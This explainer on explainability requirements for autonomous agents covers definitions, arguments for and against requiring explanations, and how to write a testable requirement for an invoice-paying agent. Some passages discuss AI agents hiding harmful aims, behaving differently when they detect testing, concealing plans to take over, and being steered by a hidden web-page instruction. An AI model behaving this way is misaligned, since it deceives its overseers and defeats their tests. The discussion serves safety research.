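# Explainability requirements for autonomous agents: when and how developers should implement them

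## What an explainability requirement asks of an autonomous agent

An explainability requirement is a stated condition that a system must be able to give certain people certain explanations in certain circumstances. An explanation here is information that helps a particular recipient understand why the system did or would do something. The recipient may be the engineer who built the system, an operator who works beside it, an accident investigator, or a member of the public affected by its decision. Software engineers call this a non-functional requirement because it concerns an attribute of the system or a constraint on it, like security or usability, rather than a task the system performs.

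*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can make decisions by itself to reach a goal. More exactly, an autonomous agent chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Examples include a robot that fetches medical kits around a hospital ward and a program built on a language model that, when told to rebook a cancelled trip, searches for flights, compares fares and pays.

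### What an agent adds to a single prediction

Most explanation methods of the past decade grew up around systems that answer one question at a time. A loan application goes in and a score comes out. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write this as y = f(x), and the usual explanation ranks the parts of x by how much each one moved y. An agent's behaviour has a different shape, which they call a trajectory:

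τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

An agent's run is a sequence of steps, each with an internal state s, an action a that the agent takes, and an observation o that it receives in return. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence, so people ask why the agent picked a particular tool, why it abandoned a strategy, where it acquired a false belief and carried it forward, and why it failed to recover from an error.

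Because an agent has memory, a mistake at its third step can surface at its thirtieth. Its tools let it change other people's databases and bank accounts. It can also delegate part of a job to another agent, so the reason for an action may lie in a program that the recipient of the explanation has never heard of. A person can discard a bad prediction before acting on it, but it isn't always possible to reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. An explanation that satisfies an investigator afterward may therefore come too late for the operator who could have stopped the agent.

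Chaduvula and colleagues tested how well older explanation methods work on agents. On an ordinary classification task, SHAP and LIME, two standard techniques that score how input features contribute to a single output, gave stable rankings (a rank correlation of 0.86). On two benchmarks of language-model agents, the same techniques could show which broad habits were associated with success across many runs, but they could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a given run. The researchers then had a language model check the log of each run against a checklist, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. Losing track of the current state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. The language model can misread a log, but it flags faults in a particular run, which is what somebody investigating a failure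 needs.

### A log is not yet an explanation

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) uses a navigation example to separate several things that people often conflate. A navigation system directs a driver off the freeway at one exit, along a slower road, and back on at the next, and the driver wonders why. The cause is a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find that message in the device's log, but the log is too long and technical to explain the detour to the average driver. An accident symbol on the map gives the same information in a form the driver can understand at a glance.

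Logging means keeping the record. Transparency is openness about a system, including its data, its design and what it did. A manufacturer that published its routing code and every traffic message would be very transparent, but most drivers would not understand the route any better. Explainability is the ability to make a system understandable to a particular person. Interpretability, as researchers on neural networks use the word, is the study of a trained network's internal workings in terms people understand. If a network had chosen the route, such a researcher might look for the part of it that responds to congestion. The finding could inform an explanation without itself being one that a driver could use.

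Documents use explainability and related terms differently, which can cause mistakes, so anyone who copies a requirement from one document into another has to check what the terms meant in the original. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, associates transparency with what happened, explainability with how the system reached a decision, and interpretability with why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Under these definitions, the accident symbol would fall mostly under interpretability.

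### From explainable agency to a software requirement

The demand for programs that explain their reasoning predates modern machine learning. Early expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules, explained those conclusions by replaying the chain of reasoning, and in 1993 Swartout and Moore called for more sophisticated explanations. Johnson built agents for tactical air combat in 1994, and van Lent and colleagues built agents for small-unit operations in 2004. These agents recorded their decisions during a mission, then explained them on request and answered what-if questions.

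Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the general ability a name, *explainable agency*. Their model case is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission alone and then goes through a debriefing with its human supervisor. They wanted four abilities from it:

- to explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each;
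- to report what it did, in more or less detail as the listener needs;
- to explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted;
- to put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

An agent with these abilities needs a way to represent its options and the criteria for choosing among them. It also needs what Langley and colleagues call an episodic memory, which stores the states it passed through, the options it weighed and the reasons for each selection. Finally, it needs a way to search this memory to answer questions. In 2017 they knew of no project that met all four criteria, though they thought much of the necessary technology already existed. They also judged that explaining a long activity afterwards is far harder than explaining single choices as they arise.

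Their proposal assumes an agent that searches through explicit plans, and it describes a kind of machine more than a requirement that a customer or regulator could impose on any machine. The second idea came from software engineering. Bohlender and Köhl's draft grew out of a seminar in January 2019. Later that year, Köhl, Baum and colleagues observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019) that people who demand explainability often leave it unclear what they are demanding. They hoped for an eventual certification process, which would need a definition of explainability.

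### The definition of 2019, part by part

Their definition has two steps, both of which Leue (2025), in *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, sets out beside later versions. In slightly plainer words:

- Something is an *explanation* of a matter X, with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G in a context C, if and only if any representative member of G who processes it in C comes to understand X in that respect.
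- A system is *explainable*, for the same X, Y, G and C, if and only if some means M is able to produce such an explanation in C.

The definition includes a **means** of producing the explanation because an explanation that exists only in theory helps nobody. Bohlender and Köhl allow the means to be the system itself, a second system or a human expert, and what it produces can be a printed manual. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, agree, and call a system *self-explainable* only if the means is part of it. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, describe a physician who reads the output of a diagnostic system and explains it to the patient. Under the broad definition, the physician makes the system explainable to the patient. A developer could also rely on that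 definition to promise that an engineer will always be available by telephone, so a requirement has to specify which means count.

The requirement includes the **matter** and its **aspect** because nobody explains a system as a whole. The driver is asking about one turn, not the routing algorithm. Chazette and colleagues reviewed 229 papers and found that writers wanted explanations of very different aspects of a system: its reasoning, internal parameters, intentions, real-world behaviour, accuracy, and knowledge of the user. A system may be explainable in some of these respects but not others.

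Whether the condition is met depends on the **target group**. A spoken message explains nothing to a deaf driver. The definition refers to a *representative* member of the group, someone with its typical knowledge and abilities, so that one driver who cannot read maps does not disqualify the accident symbol. Groups can differ greatly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, for example, separates explanations for those who build, certify or investigate a system from explanations for those who work with it while it runs.

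Bohlender and Köhl acknowledged that their draft left out **context**. An explanation that an operator could absorb in an hour may be worthless when there are only ten seconds to act. They also noticed that a means able to produce an explanation may not produce one when somebody asks. The published wording leaves this gap open, so an actual requirement has to add a duty to provide the explanation.

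The definition depends mostly on the term **understanding**. One objection is that this only replaces one unclear term with another. Bohlender and Köhl reply that understanding is the more tangible of the two, since psychologists already study it, and that a feeling of having understood is not enough. They suggest looking at effects, such as whether an engineer can find and repair a bug after hearing the explanation, but they acknowledge that an engineer who is given the finished repair could apply it without understanding anything. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber take a more formal approach, using logic to specify and verify whether the agents in a system know why a given observation occurs.

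### The revision of 2026

Several groups adjusted the definition in the following years. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compared the versions and merged them. In the merged definition, an explanation is information that *contributes to* a representative's understanding of a matter, in a context and with a *goal*. A system is explainable if it can produce, by some means, an explanation of a matter, which may belong to a different system or context.

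The definition now says "contributes to" instead of "makes understand" because explaining usually takes several exchanges. Under the older wording, the first of three helpful answers would not count as an explanation. The new wording is also easier to satisfy, since almost any relevant fact contributes something. The definition includes a goal because the same event calls for different explanations depending on whether the aim is, say, to win back a customer's trust or to reduce delays. It drops the separate "aspect" because that term added little that a well-chosen matter could not cover.

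An example shows the split between the explained system and the explaining system. Bob tries to order a coffee at a smart machine, fails several times and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself. The machine is the explained system and the app is the explaining one, and Bob encounters them at different times and in different places. Leue and colleagues present the split as a departure from all earlier definitions, which slightly overstates the change, because the 2019 definition already allowed the means of explanation to be another system. Their definition adds a separate context for the explaining system. A monitoring program that explains an agent's actions a week later has only the information somebody kept for it, and a requirement can now specify what that information must be.

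Towards the end, the same paper tightens its definition again, requiring that the information be "provably correct" and that its contribution to understanding be measurable. Information is correct if it can be deduced from proven models of the system and its surroundings. The motive is reasonable. In the paper's example, an ambulance driver asks a traffic system for a safe way through a junction, and a comforting falsehood could kill someone. But the argument rests on two invented scenarios at one junction, and the paper acknowledges that models of the surroundings always idealise. Nobody has a proven model of a large neural network in terms that a person would recognise as reasons. Taken literally, the new definition would mean that almost nothing said about a language-model agent counts as an explanation. It works better as a target for systems that engineers have modelled formally, with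 the weaker requirement of faithfulness for other systems.

### Faithful or merely plausible, built in or post hoc

A faithful explanation names what actually caused the behaviour, while a merely plausible one only sounds as if it does. Suppose the navigation system showed an accident symbol every time it left the freeway, whatever the cause. When there really was an accident, the symbol would be correct and the driver satisfied, but the explanation would still not be faithful, because the system would have shown the same symbol for a closed lane. Bohlender and Köhl use a similar test for whether a representation carries information. A street map, for example, carries information about the streets because the map would be different if the streets were different. User satisfaction is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and checking for it requires someone to vary the cause and see whether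 the explanation changes, or to inspect the mechanism.

The difference is especially pressing for language models, since they can write a fluent reason for nearly anything. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning is a self-report and can diverge from what drove the action, especially where a tool's output or a memory entry dominated the decision. They propose comparing each stated intention with the logged action and its result, and displaying the mismatches. This catches an agent that does something other than what it announced, but it would not catch a stated reason that fits the action yet played no part in producing it.

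Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some are built into the system. A person can read a small decision tree directly, and Langley's robot stores its reasons as it chooses. A *post hoc* explanation comes from a separate method, applied to a system that nobody designed to explain itself. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single case, and the user reads the simple model. This works on a finished product, but the two models may reach the same output for different reasons. Built-in explanations can also be unfaithful, if the stored "reason" is a stock phrase that played no part in the choice.

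Leue and colleagues use "post-hoc" differently, for any explanation that comes after the event. The robot's explanation at its debriefing is post-hoc in their sense, but not in the other sense, because it draws on a memory that its designers built in.

### Three kinds of agent

How much an engineer can build in depends on how the agent arrives at its actions.

Some agents have explicit goals and plans. The classic design is the belief-desire-intention agent, which stores its beliefs, goals and intended actions as separate, readable entries. Merhout and Inclezan's agent, a related design, schedules hospital nurses under twenty written rules and assigns penalty points for each breach. The penalty is seven points for putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three, and three points for splitting a nurse's days off. When a user asks why a nurse named Zelda works days, the program constructs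 a schedule in which she does not, checks which rules that schedule breaks, and bases its answer on the difference. This is a *contrastive* explanation, which answers "why this and not that?"

Other agents run on a trained policy. In machine learning, a policy is the rule, often a trained network, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. (Merhout and Inclezan use "policies" to mean their written rules.) A robot that learned to walk by trial and error has a policy made of numbers, with nothing labelled as a goal and no list of rejected alternatives, so an explanation has to come from outside methods or from interpretability research.

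Language-model agents write out goals and plans in ordinary sentences and then call tools to carry them out. This gives the recipient a ready-made account, but a trained network produces both the sentences and the tool calls, and it is uncertain whether the written plan explains the calls. Many products combine trained networks with written rules. A warehouse robot might take its plan from a language model, its grip from a trained policy and its speed limit from a written rule. If it drops a box, any of the three could be the cause.

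## Why an agent should have to explain itself, and when testing is enough

An explainability requirement costs money. Engineers have to build a way for the agent to explain itself, keep the records that explanations draw on, and sometimes give up a design that works well but that nobody can explain. Testing, which means running the agent on many cases and counting how often it does the right thing, is cheaper. Anyone arguing for explainability therefore has to identify something people need that a good test record would not give them. There are five serious candidates, and they support rather different requirements.

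### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A decision can be correct even when the reason for it is worthless. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of a chess player who chooses a move because it leaves the board looking balanced, and the move happens to be the best one available. Nobody should take this player's advice on the next move. Nor should anyone trust software that flags a man as dangerous because of his race, even if he does turn out to be dangerous.

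The argument for explanation is that an agent can choose good actions for bad reasons. A test scores only the action, so it cannot distinguish good reasons from bad ones when both lead to the same choice. Once the agent is in use, good and bad reasons will eventually lead to different choices. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and can then behave differently on new data. Developers who want to know beforehand which reasons their agent acts on therefore need more than its test score.

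Better tests weaken the argument for requiring explanations, because they leave fewer situations in which good and bad reasons lead to the same behavior. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car down on the highway. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the cause is easy to guess from the error alone, since the moon has the right shape and color. A developer could have tested for this error, but only after thinking of the moon, whereas an explanation might have shown that the software responded to any round orange light. How much such an explanation is worth depends on how much harm the first bad mistake would do, and if mistakes do little harm, it is reasonable to find them by waiting for them to happen.

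### An operator who can say no

The second argument is that explanations help people supervise an agent. To use the power to stop or overrule an agent well, an operator has to tell good decisions from bad ones, and seeing the agent's reasons makes this easier. Robbins connects the demand for explanations with "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, and takes the phrase to mean that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. The explanation should therefore go to the person who exercises that control. A heat map showing which parts of a brain scan led a system to diagnose a tumor is useless to most patients, but the physician responsible for the diagnosis can evaluate it.

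The premise that reasons help in practice is doubtful. Robbins acknowledges that the driver of an automated car may not grasp the situation in time to act, and experiments on whether explanations improve supervisors' decisions have had mixed results. Sometimes the supervisor doesn't need reasons. If an agent is about to pay $4,000 for a $400 flight, the price is enough to show the mistake. Explanations matter more when the action looks acceptable but the reason for it is wrong, as when the agent picks a plausible flight because a web page contained a hidden instruction to choose that airline.

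### Finding the cause of an accident

In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the airplane's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design let one faulty sensor cause a disaster. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, point out that one could also explain the crash by saying that the system "believed" the airplane was going up and "decided" to correct it, but that explanation would not help them do that.

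Preventing a repeat of a bad outcome requires knowing its cause, and the same outcome can have many causes, so somebody must be able to find the right one. These premises are hard to deny, but they support a narrower conclusion than people often draw. Aircraft accident investigators need flight data, design documents and engineers who can interpret them, but not an aircraft that can explain itself to its pilots.

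Knowing the cause may not lead to a repair either. Buijsman notes that developers can do little to change a trained network's behavior except retrain it on different data. Some errors may also go uninvestigated because, as Robbins points out, someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a loan may never learn that anything went wrong.

### Contesting a decision

A person who is denied a loan can object that the data were wrong, that relevant information was missing, or that the reasoning was bad. Access to the data may be enough for the first two objections. Buijsman argues that the third requires reasons, because people can agree on every fact and still dispute what follows from them. One proposed alternative would let applicants suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal, which the lender could compare with the system's. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where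 an opaque system draws its line, so the lender can't tell what a different line would change.

Vredenburgh and other philosophers whom Buijsman discusses argue for explanations even when a system makes no mistakes. They hold that people should be able to plan their lives around the rules that govern them and speak up for their own interests. That would matter even if explanations never changed an outcome, and some laws grant limited rights of this kind. Making a system more accurate does not answer this argument, which is about how institutions treat people.

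Robbins doubts that explanations help applicants much, because someone who learns that a high ratio of debt to income counted against them still may not know whether it justified a refusal. That is true, but they can take the figure to somebody who does know. A more important limit on the need for explainable software is that applicants need an explanation of the decision, which an employee can give if they review every refused application from scratch.

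### Harmful aims that tests miss

The last argument is that training can give an agent aims its developers did not intend. An agent with such an aim might behave well in every test, either because the tests never include the situation where the aim matters or because the agent can tell it is being tested. Since the aim might first show in an action that nobody can undo, developers need a way to find it without waiting for bad behavior.

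*Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay on advanced AI, considers two alternatives to looking inside the system. One is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system misbehave and train it not to, but they cannot guarantee that the search will find every failure. The other is formal verification, which proves that a system has some property for every input in a defined range. That range is hard to define when an agent can encounter almost anything. The essay concludes that some understanding of the agent's internal reasoning seems necessary, but notes that this conclusion rests on a failure to imagine another solution, not on a proof.

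### Filan's case for looking inside before release

Daniel Filan developed this argument into a research program in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). He wants developers to be able to find out, before they deploy a system, whether it is capable of causing human extinction and whether it might try. This understanding would let them keep dangerous systems out of use, though Filan does not propose a way to build safe ones.

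Filan assumes that developers will train powerful systems in simulations, and that simulations will leave things out. The real world is complicated, a deployed agent affects which situations it ends up in, and other people will change their behavior to exploit it. Some differences between training and the real world are unavoidable, and his example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Developers can't include those factors in a simulation today, but the factors may appear in the real world one day, and an agent could in principle behave well until it sees them.

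He means *mechanistic* understanding, an account of how the parts of a network produce its behavior. It should come from a trusted algorithm, and not from another machine learning system unless people have already understood and verified that system. Ideally, training would favor networks that are easier to understand. Researchers would also need a theory of what to look for, with definitions of agency, beliefs and preferences that they can apply before the system runs, because a definition that depends on watching the agent act would come too late.

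Filan lists several weaknesses himself. It may be impossible to extract the necessary information from a network in a reasonable time, and terms like "belief" and "optimization" may have no satisfactory computational definition. He rejects the alternative of scaling systems up slowly and fixing problems as they appear, because somebody will eventually use a system of a given power for the first time, and its problems may be very different from the previous system's.

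One commenter on the essay objected that he did not understand mechanistically how a laptop works, even though he had a lot of training in computer science and people design laptops to be understandable. He also estimated that a system understood in this way might cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one, even if the research went perfectly. Filan replied that only the developers have to understand the system, and that nobody knows how hard this is because few people have tried. Interpretability has advanced since then, but researchers still cannot certify that a large network has no harmful aims.

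One could gather some evidence on whether inspection finds what tests miss. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of the interpretability researcher's beliefs, describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Success would show that the tools can find a planted fault, but not that they can find an aim the network is concealing. The hopes in the account are limited to cases where the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools.

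Filan's filter also depends on what developers do with the results. He assumes they will check for disaster if checking is simple, and will not deploy a system that fails the check. That is plausible when the result is clear, but less so when it is a vague warning and a competitor is about to release something similar.

### McCluskey's proposal to require it

Peter McCluskey's essay *Require AGI to be Explainable*, written when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, proposes requiring explanations from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. McCluskey was looking for an alternative to a pause in AI development, and he thought this requirement might reduce the risk of AI systems acting against human interests. He had little sympathy, though, for the popular demand for explanations of loan decisions, which he suspected came largely from rejected applicants looking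 for a scapegoat.

He wanted testers to change something about the input, or about what the AI believes, and see whether the answer changed, rather than ask the AI for its reasons. This is a test of faithfulness, and specialized, carefully vetted AI systems would do much of the work.

McCluskey's easy example is an AI that has to classify a photograph of a leather oak, a plant that rarely grows taller than ten feet, as a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time would produce a list of effects too long to read. He asked GPT-4 for better features to vary, and it suggested height, trunk diameter, branch structure and leaf structure. Testing these requires an automated way to find the AI's estimate of, say, the plant's height, which he thought was mostly feasible. The classification might also depend on whether somebody had recently asked the AI about Christmas trees or poison oak. He expected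 that developers who had to document such influences would try to reduce them, which would make the system easier to analyze.

The question "do you plan to take over the world?" is a hard case for testing. The answer might depend on whether the AI expects to succeed, whether a person has just asked it to try, or whether its morality forbids it. The AI might also always answer "no" because admitting to such a plan would be unwise. Small changes to the question would reveal little. GPT-4's suggested factors, such as the system's programming and its lack of ambition, did not help either, because testers could not realistically vary them.

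McCluskey wanted testers to vary the AI's belief about its chance of success and see whether its answer about its plans changed. They could perhaps do this with *activation engineering*, which means changing the numbers inside a network while it runs. He saw an obvious danger that an AI that suddenly believed it could take over the world might try. He thought it safer for this to happen during a test than unexpectedly, though still not as safe as one would like. He also worried that developers might falsely claim to have found the relevant belief, and he did not know whether the test was feasible.

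His most interesting claim is that a requirement would discourage the designs that are hardest to align with human intentions, because he expected it to be much harder to meet for systems that think in inhuman concepts than for systems people can hope to understand. Olah's views give this some support. Image networks reportedly became easier to interpret as they improved, and Olah expected this to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would become increasingly alien. If so, the requirement would be hardest to meet for the most powerful systems. But this was a hypothesis, and a developer might find it easier to train a system to look understandable than to make it so.

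McCluskey expected any law to be either so broad that it blocked valuable software or full of loopholes. He also expected endless arguments about whether an explanation was adequate. He thought strong laws would become politically possible only after some alarming event, which might also persuade China to adopt them. After considering these difficulties, he gave his own proposal only a "lukewarm endorsement". That seems about right for the law he describes, because nobody knew how to do the part that would address the gravest risk.

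### London: medicine accepts what works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue against a blanket requirement for explainable AI in medicine. Doctors trust such drugs because experience and trials show that they work. Relying on plausible explanations has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

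London argues that when people know little about causes, careful measurement is a better guide than theory. Less accurate diagnostic systems miss diseases and send healthy patients for unnecessary tests, so anyone who prefers a simpler but less accurate system should be able to show a benefit that makes up for these harms. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when that evidence is missing.

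He applies this to a case in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct how it treated asthma. London replies that the network had correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care most. He would test and approve each system for a stated use. This is a good reply, but somebody has to notice the asthma pattern to realize that the network's predictions don't show who needs care most.

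Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter but argues that London measures the wrong ones. A person usually makes the final decision, and may ignore the system's good advice or follow its bad advice. An accurate system can therefore leave decisions no better than before, and mistakes are harder to correct when nobody knows the reasons. Buijsman also cites studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, add that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, which can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. But Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system does lead to better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes supports using it.

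London's conditions are the bigger obstacle to applying his argument to autonomous agents. He wants developers to limit each system to specific tasks, test it on varied data, compare it with standard care in trials and keep monitoring it afterward. A system that reads mammograms can meet those conditions, but an agent that handles whatever its user asks, with tools that change every month, has no fixed task to validate. A sufficiently capable agent might also detect that it is in a trial and act differently, which a drug cannot do. London's argument is therefore a good case for opaque tools with a narrow job, but a much weaker one for agents with a broad job.

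### Robbins: the need belongs to the decision

Robbins argues that a decision needs an explanation when it could cause harm, whoever or whatever makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be absurd to require that all children be explainable, and he thinks it equally mistaken to require this of all AI.

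Many useful systems make decisions that need no explanation. A bank's software flags a card payment as possible fraud, the bank locks the card, and the customer confirms or denies the payment. Another program checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot do harm, since a missed case leaves the caller no worse off. But he notes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one.

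For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins argues against using machine learning at all. In his view, an explanation is useful only if a person can judge whether the reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

The catch is weaker than it looks. A loan officer can recognize that an applicant's height is a bad reason for refusal without being able to list every good reason and how much each should count. Machine learning may help weigh the good reasons, while a person checks for reasons that should play no part. Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal new considerations, such as an unexpected link between eye color and a disease, but says programmers could then write these into ordinary software too. That works for one new rule but may not work for thousands of small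 rules that interact.

His main point still holds, and it is useful for agents. Developers can sort an agent's actions by the harm they can do and require explanations for only some of them. An agent that rebooks trips need not explain each search, but it should be able to explain why it canceled a ticket. Sorting actions this way can miss a harmful aim, which may influence thousands of individually harmless actions. Developers have to examine the system to find such an aim.

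### The complaint about double standards

People often cannot explain their own decisions accurately either. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and later give a financial reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, therefore argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard. Nobody expects a judge to explain a sentence by describing brain activity. People explain one another's actions in terms of beliefs and desires, for example that Mary stayed home because she wants to save for a house. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but think machines should give reasons of this everyday kind. They argue that demanding more could keep useful systems out of medicine and law.

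Psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described in Young (2022), supports part of the complaint. The researchers think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* restates the complaint as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from it. Hill disputes the second premise because the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person, whereas those inside AI systems vary widely and change quickly. The human processes, at least, will also not lead anyone to destroy humanity. People have had a long time to learn how other people's hidden motives go wrong, and have no comparable experience with a newly released model.

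Günther and Kasirzadeh give a different reason for a higher standard. Engineers choose an algorithm's design, can often inspect it and can change it, so they bear more responsibility for what it does than anyone bears for how another person's brain works. They add that everyday reasons sometimes aren't enough to explain human behavior either. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the behavior better than a supposed desire to insult people.

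Language-model agents write reasons so fluently that nearly all of them would meet the everyday standard. Hill notes that this ability is part of what worries people about advanced AI, because plausible reasons could hide a process that would otherwise alarm them. The opacity of people, which Zerilli and colleagues rightly point out, is a poor reason to accept a machine's account of itself without checking it.

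### Where testing is enough

How much an agent should have to explain depends largely on four features of its work. The first is **severity**. A bad move in Go harms nobody, whereas a wrong dose can kill. The second is **reversibility**. The fraud program can be opaque partly because a customer can unlock the card with one call. An agent that drafts emails likewise needs to explain less than one that sends them.

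**Novelty** matters because test results are evidence only about conditions like those tested. A warehouse robot that repeats the same route every day soon builds up a relevant record, but an agent on the open internet keeps meeting situations nobody tested. Developers may also misjudge how severe or reversible its mistakes in those situations would be.

The fourth feature is whether somebody **independently checks every output**. Buijsman describes a breast cancer screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the images separately, and a patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved work. At a health insurer, software approved the clear claims and sent all the others to employees, who decided without AI assistance, so a person could explain every rejection. A supervisor who only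 approves an agent's recommendations does not provide the same protection, because the recommendation has already shaped their judgment.

Autonomous agents usually lack this last protection. Their developers can still change the other features by capping what an agent may spend, having it buy refundable tickets, keeping it to familiar websites and sending large payments to a person who decides independently. Such limits are often easier to implement than a faithful explanation, and with them ordinary testing may be enough. But they offer little protection against an agent that can get around them and has a reason to try, which is the case Filan and McCluskey had in mind.

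## How to write an explainability requirement that can be tested

A company receives about 2,000 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to pay them. The agent will read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, check that the warehouse recorded the delivery, and either pay it or hold it for a person to review. Money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover, suppliers keep using invoice formats that are new to the agent, and nobody plans to check every payment. The finance director therefore has good reason to want explanations, and adds the requirement "Payments must be explainable" to the developer's contract.

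The developer could satisfy that line with almost anything, including a log file or the words "This invoice met our payment criteria" under every transfer. No test could prove a breach, because the line leaves out who has to understand what, and by when. To fix it, the company has to pick the recipients, find out what they need to know, choose the content, timing and level of detail, and set a test that the agent could fail.

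### Who needs to know

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, has a useful list of recipients. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The invoice agent's user is the accounts clerk who can stop a payment. A supplier waiting for money is roughly a bystander, and an outside auditor does much the same job as a certifier. If money goes missing, a fraud investigator and perhaps a lawyer will have questions.

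It makes sense to write a separate requirement for each recipient, because the clerk needs a sentence or two before the payment goes out and the investigator needs a detailed record weeks later.

The groups are less distinct in practice. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites interviews in which people took on the viewpoints of roles other than their own. For example, a clerk who spots a strange payment temporarily acts as an investigator. Tying a requirement to a task, such as deciding whether to stop a payment, is therefore safer than tying it to a job title.

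### Why asking people directly misleads

If developers ask the clerks whether they would like an explanation of each payment, most will probably say yes. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder et al., 2025) describes this as the "why-not mentality", in which people accept any explanation they are offered because they see no downside. People's answers about imagined situations can also differ from what they want in real ones, which researchers call hypothetical bias.

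How developers ask users about explanations affects the answers they get. Chazette and Schneider (2020) surveyed 107 people in Brazil and Germany, who imagined that a navigation system had suggested an unfamiliar route for a familiar trip. About 72% of the answers expressed interest or extreme interest in an explanation. But 66% of the participants wanted explanations only on request, and the disadvantage they mentioned most often was unnecessary information. Chazette and Schneider also cite an earlier interview and diary study of people's everyday use of services such as YouTube and Amazon, in which participants rarely wanted explanations. The services were different, so the method may not account for the whole gap, but a company that relied only on hypothetical questions about interest would probably build more explanations than users want.

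Researchers have tried to detect the need for explanations from biometric data, so far without reliable results. It is simpler to ask people about their work. An interviewer can ask a clerk to go through the last five payments they stopped, or wished they had stopped, and list the records they opened before deciding. To find out whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read, the interviewer can also ask whether the clerk would read it ninety times a day.

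Klünder and colleagues compared ways of holding such conversations with employees of a large German IT consulting company about their personnel management software. They ran two focus groups of six people, 18 interviews and an online survey with 188 usable responses. Interviews produced the most distinct needs relative to the time spent. The survey produced the most needs overall, but many were repeats. Half of the interviewees and one focus group saw a list of types of explanation at the start, such as system behavior and privacy. The others spoke freely first and saw the list afterward, which produced more needs and a wider variety. In the interviews, this order took less than five extra minutes on average.

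The practical advice is to interview people before surveying them, let them talk before showing them categories, and use the survey to find out how common each need is. But the study counted needs, and a longer list isn't necessarily better if people agree to any explanation they're offered. The company still has to find out which needs affect what a clerk does. Suppose the interviews show that clerks stop payments for three reasons: the price doesn't match the order, the goods never arrived, or the bank account isn't the one on file.

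### Two published checklists

IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each group of recipients. For each level, an assessor decides whether the required property is demonstrably present. Companies can use the levels to specify a system before building it or to assess a finished one. Winfield and colleagues explain that level 1 reflects what well-designed systems already offered, while some higher levels deliberately went beyond what engineers then knew how to do. For end users, the levels would apply to the invoice agent roughly as follows.

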